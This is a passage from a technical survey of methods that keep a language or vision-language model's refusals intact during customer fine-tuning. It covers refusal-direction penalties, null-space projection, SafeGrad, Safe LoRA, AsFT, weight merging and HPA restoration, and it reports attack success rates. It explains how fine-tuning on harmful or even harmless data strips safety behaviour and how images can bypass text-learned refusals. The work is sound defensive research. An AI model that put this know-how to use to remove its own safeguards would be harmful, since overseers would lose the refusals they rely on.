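| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Strong penalty first, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

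The penalty alone prevented much of the safety loss without reducing accuracy. On Llama 2, the 1,000 safety examples alone gave an ASR of 35.3 percent, so the combination worked better than either part. SPPFT did worse on both measures, with an ASR of 47.4 percent and a task accuracy of 59.6 percent.

The extra epochs increase training compute. The Llama models needed about four epochs with the strong penalty before the ten ordinary ones, and Qwen2 needed about sixteen. Adding safety data halved these numbers. Du and colleagues measured harmfulness and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which a provider would have to check separately.

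Asif and Amiri protect several refusal directions at each layer instead of one. They keep the original model frozen and learn small edits that change a hidden state from h to h̃. If the columns of a matrix B are the refusal directions, then BBᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them, and the training loss is

L_task + λ · average of ‖BBᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²

summed over the edited layers. Edits in all other directions are free. Their 2026 test of different strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, which had an ASR of 7 percent before training, follows the same pattern as the toy example.

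| λ | ASR | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6 |
| 0.10 | 12% | 77.2 |
| 0.20 | 9% | 76.4 |
| 0.50 | 7% | 74.9 |

Adding the penalty at λ = 0.1 lowered the ASR by 29 points and task performance by 0.9 points. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the ASR by only two more points and task performance by another 1.5. After fine-tuning on harmless medical exam questions, RefusalGuard had an ASR of 4.0 percent on AdvBench and a task accuracy of 77.5 percent, compared with 35.0 and 79.2 percent for LoRA. The two methods differ in how they train as well as in the penalty, so the table is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

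Providers also have to decide which layers to protect. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalizes squared movement along a safety direction only in layers that a diagnostic procedure selects. This could miss some damage, since fine-tuning can change the layer where the refusal direction appears, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found in text models. Du and colleagues' results favor covering every layer. On Llama 2, a light penalty on the last layer alone left the ASR at 48.3 percent, compared with 28.8 percent with a penalty on all layers.

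All these results come from text models, and there appears to be no published test of a refusal-direction penalty on a VLM. The method should be easy to apply, since a VLM's backbone has the same kind of hidden states, but a direction computed from written requests may protect little of the model's behavior with images. Li and colleagues needed far more directions to capture safety for images than for text. A provider that tries the method should compute the directions from harmful and harmless image-text pairs, expect to need many of them, and check whether protecting so many slows learning on the customer's task.

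### Choosing a lower LoRA rank

Lowering the LoRA rank seems like a simple way to limit the damage to safety, because the update can then change a layer's output in fewer directions. It also saves memory.

However, a model can lose its refusals through weight changes in very few directions. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained text models on harmful examples with rank-16 LoRA, then removed the two strongest directions from the update to each matrix. In four models, this brought refusals back to between 76 and 100 percent. If two directions can carry most of the damage, even a rank-2 update could cause it. These were short runs that trained only the attention matrices, and the repair was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B after longer training or when more matrices were trainable. Harmless data can also weaken safety at a fairly low rank. Du and colleagues' rank-8 runs on such data raised Llama 2's ASR from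 6.1 to 61.2 percent.

The rank also doesn't limit the size of the update. A rank-1 correction can move a layer's output as far as training pushes it, though only along a single line. Limiting the size requires a penalty, a lower learning rate or fewer steps. A provider can reasonably choose the smallest rank that learns the customer's task well, but should measure any improvement in safety rather than assume it.

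## Removing updates along safety-relevant directions

Projection methods remove changes that a penalty on the refusal direction only discourages. The provider estimates the safety subspace and removes the part of each update that lies along it, so training can change the model only in other directions. The customer's task may require changes along some of the removed directions, and the method does not protect refusals of harmful requests that the estimate missed.

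Researchers developed these methods for text models, and all the results below come from text models. The five main methods, GuardSpace, CWAC, SafeGrad, Safe LoRA and AsFT, appear to have no published tests on VLMs.

### Null-space projection

The aim is to let a weight matrix W change while its outputs on harmful prompts stay the same. The procedure for one layer has five steps:

1. Run a calibration set of harmful prompts through the original model and record the activations that enter the layer, one vector per token. These vectors are the columns of a matrix X.
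2. Write down the condition. If training adds ΔW to W, the outputs on these prompts don't change when (W + ΔW)X = WX, which means ΔW X = 0.
3. Compute C = XXᵀ. X may have tens of thousands of columns, but C is only as large as the layer's input, typically 4096 by 4096 in a 7-billion-parameter backbone. C can replace X because ΔW C ΔWᵀ = (ΔW X)(ΔW X)ᵀ, so ΔW C is zero exactly when ΔW X is.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the recorded activations along its eigenvector, so a near-zero eigenvalue marks a direction that the harmful prompts hardly use.
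5. Collect the eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Q, build P = QQᵀ, and replace ΔW with ΔW P.

The layer now computes Wx + ΔW(Px). P removes the part of the input that resembles the calibration prompts, and the update acts only on the rest. If every eigenvalue that the provider treats as near zero is at most τ, the layer's outputs on the calibration prompts change in total by at most √τ times the size of ΔW. With LoRA, the projected update is B(AP). AP has the same dimensions as A, so the projection doesn't make the stored file larger.

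### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and fine-tuning on the customer's data produces the update (3, 4). The calibration set contains one harmful text prompt, with activation (1, 0). C then has an eigenvalue of 1 along (1, 0) and 0 along (0, 1). P keeps only the second coordinate, so the projected update is (0, 4).

| Input | Activation | Effect of (3, 4) | Effect of (0, 4) |
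|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text prompt | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Customer's task | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Harmful image | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The model produces the same output for the harmful text prompt as it did before fine-tuning. It loses half of what it learned for the customer's task, because that task's activation lies partly along the protected direction. The harmful image gets no protection, because nothing in the calibration set resembled it.

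Projecting during training instead of afterwards can even make the model less safe. The model can recover the full effect on the task by learning (0, 8), since 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, but this doubles the effect on the harmful image to 8. The calibration set therefore has to contain images.

But adding the image to the calibration set makes both eigenvalues 1, so P becomes zero and the model can't learn anything. A real layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room for learning, but each protected direction still limits what the model can learn from the customer's data.

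The threshold for "near zero" matters for the same reason. Suppose the second calibration prompt has the activation (0, 0.1) instead, so the eigenvalue is 0.01. A threshold of exactly zero again blocks all learning, while a threshold of 0.05 keeps the update (0, 4), which changes the output on that prompt by 0.4.

### GuardSpace

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduced GuardSpace, which applies null-space projection throughout LoRA training. GuardSpace also initializes B and A from parts of the weight matrix W that matter little for harmful prompts, whereas ordinary LoRA starts from BA = 0.

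To find those parts, GuardSpace computes a singular value decomposition of WC, which splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces ordered by strength. Multiplying by C first makes the pieces that respond to harmful prompts the strongest. It then multiplies the pieces by the inverse of C, so that they add up to W again. The 128 weakest pieces become B and A, and the rest stay frozen. GuardSpace also subtracts BAP from W, so that the model gives exactly its original answers when training begins.

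In the main tests, the training set had 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful. A classifier judged the replies to new malicious prompts, and the unsafe rate is the share it flagged as unsafe. The table shows what each part contributed when Llama 2 Chat 7B was fine-tuned on school math problems. Before fine-tuning, the model had an unsafe rate of 2.4 percent and a math accuracy of 13.8 percent.

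| Training | Unsafe rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| New starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Projection accounts for nearly all of GuardSpace's safety. GuardSpace's higher accuracy is harder to credit to the method, because its updates had a rank of 128 and plain LoRA's had a rank of 8.

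The unsafe rate was 24.8 percent with 120 calibration prompts and leveled off at 4 to 6 percent with more than 220. Results were similar across three sets of harmful prompts, but all three contained only text.

On Gemma 2 9B, the unsafe rate was 2.8 percent with GuardSpace, compared with 50.0 percent with plain LoRA. Math accuracy with GuardSpace was 70.2 percent, about the same as with plain LoRA but below the original model's 77.2 percent, so anyone fine-tuning to improve math accuracy would have done better to keep the original model.

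The details of a projection method can matter a lot. SaLoRA rests on a similar idea, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it as preserving activations on safety prompts. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA, it did worse than every other method they compared.

### CWAC and drifting activations

In April 2026, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argued that constraints on weights alone are not enough. A layer's output can change because its weights change or because its input does. If h is the original input to the layer and Δh is the change in it, the output before the layer's nonlinear step changes by approximately

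ΔW h + W Δh

Projection makes the first term small. The second can still be large, because unchanged weights pass on any change in their input.

How much this matters depends on which layers the provider projects. If every trained layer has its own projection, the first layer's outputs on the calibration prompts stay the same, so the second layer's inputs do too, and so on through the model. The second term then vanishes for those prompts. It remains if the provider trains some matrices without projecting them, and the projections don't control it for prompts outside the calibration set. Small errors from near-zero eigenvalues can build up from layer to layer.

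Peng and colleagues' method, CWAC, combines projection with a penalty on activations. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. About 70 percent of the autoencoder's training text consists of harmful prompts that the original model refused, so many of its features should relate to refusal. During fine-tuning, the penalty is the squared change in these features on a fresh batch of harmful prompts.

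Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three harmless tasks: rating film reviews, sorting news and solving math problems. The average unsafe rate of Llama 2 Chat 7B was 52.5 percent after plain fine-tuning and 10.8 percent with CWAC, and task accuracy was about 85 percent with both. Mistral 7B's unsafe rate with CWAC was much higher, at 24.2 percent. Projection alone and the penalty alone each beat most competing methods, and combining them worked best on all four models.

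CWAC is less effective when more of the training data is harmful or the learning rate is higher. When half of the film-review data was harmful, Llama 2's unsafe rate was 30.8 percent with CWAC, against 82.0 percent after plain fine-tuning. In another test, raising the learning rate to 0.0001 increased the unsafe rate from 35 to 68 percent. A higher learning rate makes ΔW larger, including the part that projection does not remove. CWAC also requires the provider to train a good sparse autoencoder for each model it offers, which took about 100 million tokens here.

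### SafeGrad

A provider can also decide at each training step what to remove. SafeGrad, which comes from the same work as the KL penalty described earlier, does this with gradients. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. At every step, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient from the customer's examples, g_user, and one from safety data, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the task would harm safety. SafeGrad then replaces the task gradient with

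g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

which is the part of it perpendicular to the safety gradient.

For example, let g_user be (3, 4) and g_safe be (−1, 0). Their dot product is −3, and the formula gives (0, 4). If g_safe were (1, 0), the gradients would agree and SafeGrad would leave (3, 4) unchanged, whereas null-space projection would remove the 3 in either case. SafeGrad therefore keeps more of the task update. However, it removes only one direction per step, and its estimate of that direction depends on the few safety examples in the current batch. After the projection, SafeGrad adds a multiple of g_safe to the step, so the model also keeps training on safety.

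The projection changes the gradient very little when the customer's data is harmless. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, the conflicting part is 16 percent of the gradient's length and under 3 percent of its squared length.

SafeGrad nevertheless did very well against harmful data. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to rate film reviews and gave each defense that used safety data 100 safety examples.

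| Training | Unsafe rate, 5% harmful | Unsafe rate, 25% harmful | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety data mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

The middle row shows the risk of mixing in a fixed amount of safety data, which worked with 5 percent harmful examples but mostly failed with 25 percent. The last row combines projection with the KL penalty, so we can't tell from it which of them caused the improvement. The projection removes so little that the penalty probably accounts for much of the improvement, and for almost all of any protection on harmless data.

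Projection can also protect general tasks from safety training. NSPO, the method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), fills the calibration matrix with activations from general tasks and projects the safety update, so that safety training disturbs those tasks less. A provider could use this method in a repair run after fine-tuning, with activations from the customer's own images. It might prevent losses like the collapse on yes-or-no questions that followed a second run on VLGuard.

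### Safe LoRA and AsFT

Two other methods use no harmful prompts. They compare two releases of the same model, from before and after its developer trained it to chat and refuse harmful requests, and treat the difference in weights, V, as the direction of safety. Unlike null-space projection, which removes changes along protected directions, these methods keep changes along V and suppress the rest.

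Safe LoRA is the older of the two. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply it once, after training has finished. For each LoRA update ΔW, they compute CΔW, where

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise, the update stays as it is.

Safe LoRA was tested on Llama 2 Chat 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 chat summaries and 100 harmful examples. Replacing 7 of the 64 updates lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 45.5 to 8.8 percent, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8. After fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset, Safe LoRA lowered the ASR from 86.7 to 6.7 percent. Llama 3 8B needed changes to about 35 percent of its updates, and its ASR fell from 20.6 to 10.3 percent.

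The formula may not work for the reason its designers gave. C is not a true projection, because it also rescales the update. If V had 4096 equal singular values of size s, C would multiply every update by s/64, and s is probably small because chat training changes the weights only modestly. Safe LoRA may therefore work mostly by shrinking the updates it selects to nearly zero. Consistent with this, when Hsu and colleagues trained a model on purely harmful data and then replaced every update, its scores returned almost exactly to their original values, with an ASR of 3.03 percent both before training and after the replacement.

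AsFT applies the same idea during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that moving Llama 2's weights along V hardly affected safety, while fairly small moves along a harmful update destroyed it. They call the safe region a narrow basin. AsFT adds a penalty on the part of the update that is perpendicular to V:

L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where C here stands for a true projection onto V. They tested AsFT on news sorting, with up to 20 percent harmful data. The average unsafe rate fell from 21.5 percent with plain fine-tuning to 4.1 percent, and accuracy stayed at about 83 percent. Safe LoRA scored 6.8 and 81.0 percent.

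In other tests, AsFT kept some models from learning much of their task. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, trained models on school math. Accuracy was lower with AsFT than with plain fine-tuning for Llama 2 Chat 7B (19.7 versus 41.2 percent) and Gemma 2 9B (36.6 versus 69.8 percent), but not for Qwen2.5 7B. Peng and colleagues also found that AsFT reduced Llama 3 8B's math accuracy by about 36 points.

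AsFT's measurements suggest a cause. The cosine similarity with V averaged 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. More than 99.99 percent of the squared length of even a random update is therefore perpendicular to V, so the penalty may fall on nearly all learning, useful or harmful. The model can still learn enough when λ is low or the task is easy.

### One comparison

The GuardSpace tests compare three of these methods under the same training, using Llama 2 Chat 7B and school math. The first three columns give the unsafe rate for different shares of harmful data.

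| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 28.0% |

GuardSpace was clearly the strongest on harmful data. The first column is weak evidence about harmless data in general, because training on math problems barely weakened the model's safety even without a defense. Safe LoRA's score and accuracy on clean data are identical to plain LoRA's, so it may not have replaced any updates there.

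Single scores are also noisy. At 15 percent harmful data, plain LoRA's unsafe rate was 34.0 percent, far lower than at 10 or 20 percent. Scores from different research groups are even harder to compare. Peng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 52.2 percent after plain fine-tuning of the same model on harmless math, compared with 8.8 percent here.

### Can safety be separated from usefulness?

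All of these methods assume that the directions that matter for safety differ enough from those that matter for other tasks to be separated. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen text models and rejected it. They used the strongest directions of the difference between a base model and its safer version as the candidate safety subspace, and ran four experiments.

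First, they trained one copy of each model on math problems and another on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The subspace contained the same share of both updates. Its directions had a larger effect than random ones on both copies, making the math model better at math and the harmful model more harmful.

Next, they trained on a mixture with 20 percent harmful data and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, with no extra gain in safety.

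The third experiment tested whether a safety subspace exists elsewhere in the weights. If one does, updates from safety training and harmful training should share directions, because both change refusals, though in opposite ways. But the updates from harmful training overlapped most with those from math training.

In a final comparison, activations on two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with activations on math prompts.

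This is a serious objection to Safe LoRA and AsFT because both rely on the difference between two releases. It is also consistent with AsFT's losses on math. However, the models tested were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and some hardly became harmful. Harmful training raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's harmfulness score only from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a selective effect would be hard to detect.

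The objection is weaker against null-space projection, which doesn't need a direction that serves only safety. It protects every direction that harmful prompts use, so the model must be able to learn the customer's task through updates along the others. If the task shares directions with the harmful prompts, it loses the part of the update that lies along them, as in the worked example. The accuracy figures for GuardSpace and CWAC suggest that this loss lowers accuracy only slightly on simple text tasks.

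A model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when their subspaces overlap. Two clouds of points can spread over the same plane but have different centers, and a straight line can then separate them. The fourth experiment's result is therefore consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that linear probes reliably recognized harmful requests.

The most direct reply came in 2026. Kim and colleagues accept that safety is spread over many weights, but argue that this depends on the coordinates. Suppose that a harmful prompt has the activation (0.6, 0.8). Both weights affect the output, so freezing only the first leaves the second free to change it. Now describe the same weights with new axes, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Freezing the first new coordinate fully protects the prompt, because the second axis is perpendicular to its activation:

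−0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

Like null-space projection, WSR-Tune takes its new axes from the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, but it uses activations from harmful prompts and their refusals. It then measures how strongly the loss on these refusals depends on each new coordinate, freezes the most important 10 percent of coordinates, and trains the rest.

The table shows the average ASR over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak after a safety-trained Llama 2 7B model was further trained on math.

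| Frozen during training | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0% |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the new coordinates | 14.7% |

Freezing a tenth of the new coordinates protected the model better than freezing half of the original weights. The gain was much smaller on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Meta's own release. There, when Kim and colleagues froze the most important original weights, the ASR was 9.2 percent and math accuracy was 40.4 percent. With the new coordinates, the ASR was 6.9 percent and math accuracy was 39.0 percent. These results suggest that a partial separation, found with harmful activations instead of a difference between releases, can be useful in practice, but they aren't enough to refute Ponkshe and colleagues.

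### Applying projection to a VLM

A VLM's backbone has the same kinds of matrices as a text model, so a provider could already apply any of these methods to it. The closest VLM method appears to be HPA, which combines an orthogonality constraint with weight restoration. Wang, Che and colleagues designed it for training on a sequence of visual tasks.

The calibration set would need the most work. Gulati and Raval warn that images can bypass safety behavior learned mainly from text, and projection based on text prompts would not preserve any refusals the model has learned for images. The set should include harmful requests paired with an unrelated picture, requests typed into an image, and pictures that are themselves harmful. As with the KL penalty, the provider should leave out attacks that the original model answers. CWAC already does this with its calibration prompts.

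Images also quickly use up the directions available for updates. LLaVA-1.5 turns each picture into 576 vectors, so 500 pictures give X at least 288,000 columns, while 520 text prompts of about 20 tokens each give it roughly 10,000. Both numbers exceed the 4096 dimensions of a typical layer, so few eigenvalues are likely to be exactly zero, and the result depends on the threshold below which they are treated as zero. Harmful and harmless pictures also share edges, colors and everyday objects, so protecting everything that harmful pictures activate could block much of what a customer wants the model to learn about machine parts.

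Providers usually train the projector along with the backbone. This changes the vectors that the backbone receives for every image, including the harmful ones in the calibration set, so the projections in the backbone protect activations that no longer occur. To avoid this, providers can freeze the projector, which is simpler, or give each of its layers its own projection.

Safe LoRA and AsFT need a suitable pair of models instead of a calibration set. For LLaVA-1.5, the obvious pair is Vicuna and the base version of Llama 2, but the difference between their weights comes entirely from text training, so it contains no information about refusing harmful images.

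Before training, a provider can estimate how much null-space projection will limit learning on the customer's task. It runs some of the customer's examples through the model and computes what share of their squared activation length remains after multiplication by P. In the worked example, the task input (0.8, 0.6) keeps 0.6², or 36 percent. If the share falls close to zero once the calibration set includes images, the provider should raise the threshold or choose another method.

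## Merging and restoring weights after training

A provider can also keep the training unchanged and repair the fine-tuned model afterward by editing its weights. Weight merging averages these weights with those of a safer model. Restoration methods return selected weights to their values before fine-tuning. The provider can try several strengths of either edit without retraining, so most of the effort goes into testing the results.

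### A weighted average of two VLMs

The main test of merging on VLMs comes from 2024, in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* Lee, Kim and colleagues took the VLM they had built from Llama 2 Chat and made two versions of it. One was the very safe but over-refusing model from the second run on VLGuard. For the other, they trained the VLM on multimodal chat conversations, which left it good at visual tasks and unsafe. They then combined the two:

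θ_merged = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_chat

The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.30 in the chat model, an α of 0.4 gives

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38

Raising α, the safe model's share of the merged weights, lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the visual score. To choose a ratio, Lee, Kim and colleagues averaged the visual score with a safety score, which was 100 minus the mean of the text and image ASR. This average was highest at α = 0.4, with the chat model making up the other 60 percent.

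They also tried TIES and DARE, which are more elaborate ways of merging. TIES discards small weight changes. If the two models' changes to a weight go in opposite directions, it keeps only the change in the dominant direction. DARE randomly drops a share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

| Model | ASR, text | ASR, images | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting VLM | 54.4% | 96.2% | 64.3 |
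| Safety-tuned version | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.3 |
| Linear merge, α = 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 61.6 |
| TIES merge | 0.4% | 1.8% | 60.7 |
| DARE merge | 0.9% | 1.4% | 61.1 |

The linear merge was as safe as the safety-tuned model and recovered 19 of the 22 points that model had lost on visual tasks. TIES and DARE scored within about a point of the linear merge on every measure, so these results give no reason to prefer the more complicated methods.

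Some algebra helps explain the result. Both versions started from the same weights, θ₀, and each added its own update, so the merged model is

θ₀ + 0.4 δ_safe + 0.6 δ_chat

The merged model kept only 40 percent of the safety update and still stopped nearly every attack, which suggests that the full run on VLGuard went much further than necessary. The chat model may also have contributed little. A model with the same share of the safety update and no chat update might have worked about as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

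Merging cost much more when Lee, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna as the backbone.

| Vicuna-based VLM | ASR, text | ASR, images | XSTest, harmless refused | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned | 57.6% | 93.1% | 24.7% | 61.9 |
| Safety-tuned | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9 |
| Linear merge | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4 |

The over-refusal results are the best argument for merging, because the merged model lost no safety and refused only about a third as many harmless prompts. But its visual score, an average of three benchmarks, was 12.5 points below the chat model's. A change in answer format may account for some of that loss. The safety-tuned Llama 2 version's score had collapsed on MME, a yes-or-no benchmark, and a 37.5-point drop on MME alone would lower the average by 12.5 points.

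Neither experiment included a customer's task. The chat model was trained on general conversation, and the visual benchmarks are also general. A model fine-tuned to label defects in gears may need to keep more than 60 percent of its update. The provider therefore has to repeat the sweep with the customer's own test questions, and should also measure over-refusal, because the score used to choose 0.4 doesn't include it.

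### Moving back toward the original model

A provider without a safety-tuned version can average the fine-tuned model with the original. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on text models, using

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_original + λ θ_tuned

With LoRA this is just W + λBA, so the provider only has to multiply the stored update by λ.

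They fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks, with three random seeds each, and tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose the value that did best on held-out task examples, without considering safety. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The medical scores measure similarity to reference answers and the reasoning scores are accuracies, both out of 100.

| Model and task | ASR, original | ASR, fine-tuned | ASR, merged | Task score, fine-tuned → merged |
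|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 57.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8 → 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 57.5 → 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 65.9 → 67.0 |

These safety gains came with almost no loss in task performance. Task scores rose in three of the four rows, perhaps because shrinking the update undoes some overfitting. Farn and colleagues had already noticed that their models did better early in training than after the full three epochs.

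DARE usually performed about as well as the plain average, but for Llama 3 on the medical task it left the attack success rate at 23.4 percent. The study selected λ separately for each method, so the cause might be a larger λ rather than DARE itself. The experiments included no jailbreaks and no harmful training data.

Moving back toward the original can't add refusals that the original lacked. *LSSF* (2026) therefore adds something to the fine-tuned text model instead of shrinking its update:

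θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α P δ_safe

Here δ_safe is a safety update, and P projects it onto a low-rank safety subspace. The method aims to cancel the harmful part of the fine-tuning and keep the task part. This again works only if the two can be separated, which Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments put in doubt.

### Merging only the degraded layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, combined Safe LoRA's layer test with merging. They first train a separate LoRA update, ΔW_s, on up to 2,500 safety examples. The provider needs only one such update per model and can reuse it for every customer. After a customer's job, they apply Safe LoRA's test to each fine-tuned update, ΔW_f, and replace any update that fails with

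α ΔW_f + (1 − α) ΔW_s

The other updates stay as they are. The best similarity thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. The best mixtures kept 60 to 90 percent of the customer's update in the merged layers.

The table shows the results for two text models fine-tuned on school math. ASR is the share of unsafe replies on DirectHarm.

| Training or repair | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, ASR |
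|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Plain LoRA | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Safety data mixed in | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Merged with the original | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept all of the math accuracy and made both models safer than the originals, which is possible because the safety update adds refusals that the originals lacked.

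Merging with the original model did much worse here than in Farn and colleagues' tests, especially on Qwen2.5. This may not be a fair test of merging, because the formula Djuhera and colleagues give for this baseline adds half of each original weight to the fine-tuned weight instead of averaging the two.

SafeMERGE's layer test may not find the damaged layers. It relies on the weight difference between two releases of a model, which also causes problems for Safe LoRA and AsFT. SafeMERGE can tolerate a poor test better than Safe LoRA can, because it merges safe weights into every layer it selects. Merging as few as eight updates lowered the attack success rate substantially, and SafeMERGE merged 29 of the 64 updates in Llama 3.1.

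TIES was unreliable in this setting. On Qwen2.5, it gave a math accuracy of 56.7 percent, close to the model's 54.6 percent before fine-tuning, and an attack success rate of 15.5 percent. Its good result on the Llama 2 VLM is therefore weak evidence that it would work on another VLM.

To use SafeMERGE on a VLM, a provider would have to train the safety update on image-text examples.

### Restoring individual weights

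Averaging treats all the weights in a layer alike. A finer repair decides weight by weight which changes to keep.

*Model Tailor* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps about 10 percent of a VLM's fine-tuned weights and returns the rest to their original values. Its aim was to preserve earlier visual skills, not refusals. It chooses which weights to keep by combining how far each one moved with an estimate of how much the new task would suffer if it moved back. It then adjusts the kept weights to compensate for the restored ones.

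A small part of a fine-tuning update can hold most of the new skill, but the provider has to choose the right part. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on captions for Flickr30k, a set of everyday photographs, lowered its VizWiz score from 50.0 to 27.2. Model Tailor, which keeps only a selected share of the weight changes, raised the VizWiz score to 42.3, while the caption score fell only from 77.1 to 75.4. When DARE kept the same share of the changes at random, the caption score fell to 25.6.

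*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for text models, estimates how much fine-tuning has reduced safety, then selects the weight changes that preserve the most task performance while keeping the total safety loss under a limit. It then applies a correction, called a safety compensation vector, to offset some of the remaining loss.

### How HPA chooses what to restore

Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA, CVPR 2026) is the closest thing to a restoration method built for safe VLMs. After each fine-tuning job, Wang, Che and colleagues add the LoRA update to the weights, then apply HPA to every linear layer. Let W_old be a layer's weight matrix before the job and W_new the matrix after it.

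The calibration set combines 128 task examples from the customer's data with only 8 safety examples. Each safety example has a harmful image, a harmful instruction and the original model's safe answer, so the provider doesn't need the data from the model's safety training. The eight images supply 4,608 vectors in LLaVA-1.5, which is more data than the number of examples suggests, but they can cover only a few kinds of harm.

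HPA gives every weight a safety score and a task score. For the weight in row i and column j, the safety score is

(W_new − W_old)²ᵢⱼ / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with H = 2XᵀX

The rows of X are the layer's input activations on the safety examples. The task score has the same numerator but takes X from the task examples. If the layer's inputs were uncorrelated, dividing by [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ would equal multiplying by twice the sum of the squared activations of input j. A weight therefore scores high when training changed it a lot and its input is strongly active on the examples used for that score.

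Suppose a weight moved by 0.1, and the squares of its inputs sum to 5 on the safety examples and 0.5 on the task examples. The safety score is 2 × 0.1² × 5 = 0.1, and the task score is 2 × 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.01. This change affects the harmful requests much more than the customer's task, so it is a good one to undo.

HPA then averages the scores down each column and restores whole columns. A column contains all the weights that multiply one input. The share of columns that HPA restores, p, falls in a straight line from 15 percent at the start of the backbone to 5 percent at the end:

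p = 15 − 10 × (layer / number of layers)

At layer 16 of 32, p is 10 percent, or about 410 of a matrix's 4,096 columns. For this layer, the procedure is:

1. List the 20 percent of columns with the highest safety scores, which is 819 columns. Make a second list of the same length from the task scores. Both lists are always twice as long as the number of columns to restore.
2. Restore the columns that appear only on the safety list. If 600 columns are on both lists, this restores 219.
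3. Fill the remaining 191 places from the 600 shared columns, taking those with the highest value of (safety score − α × task score).

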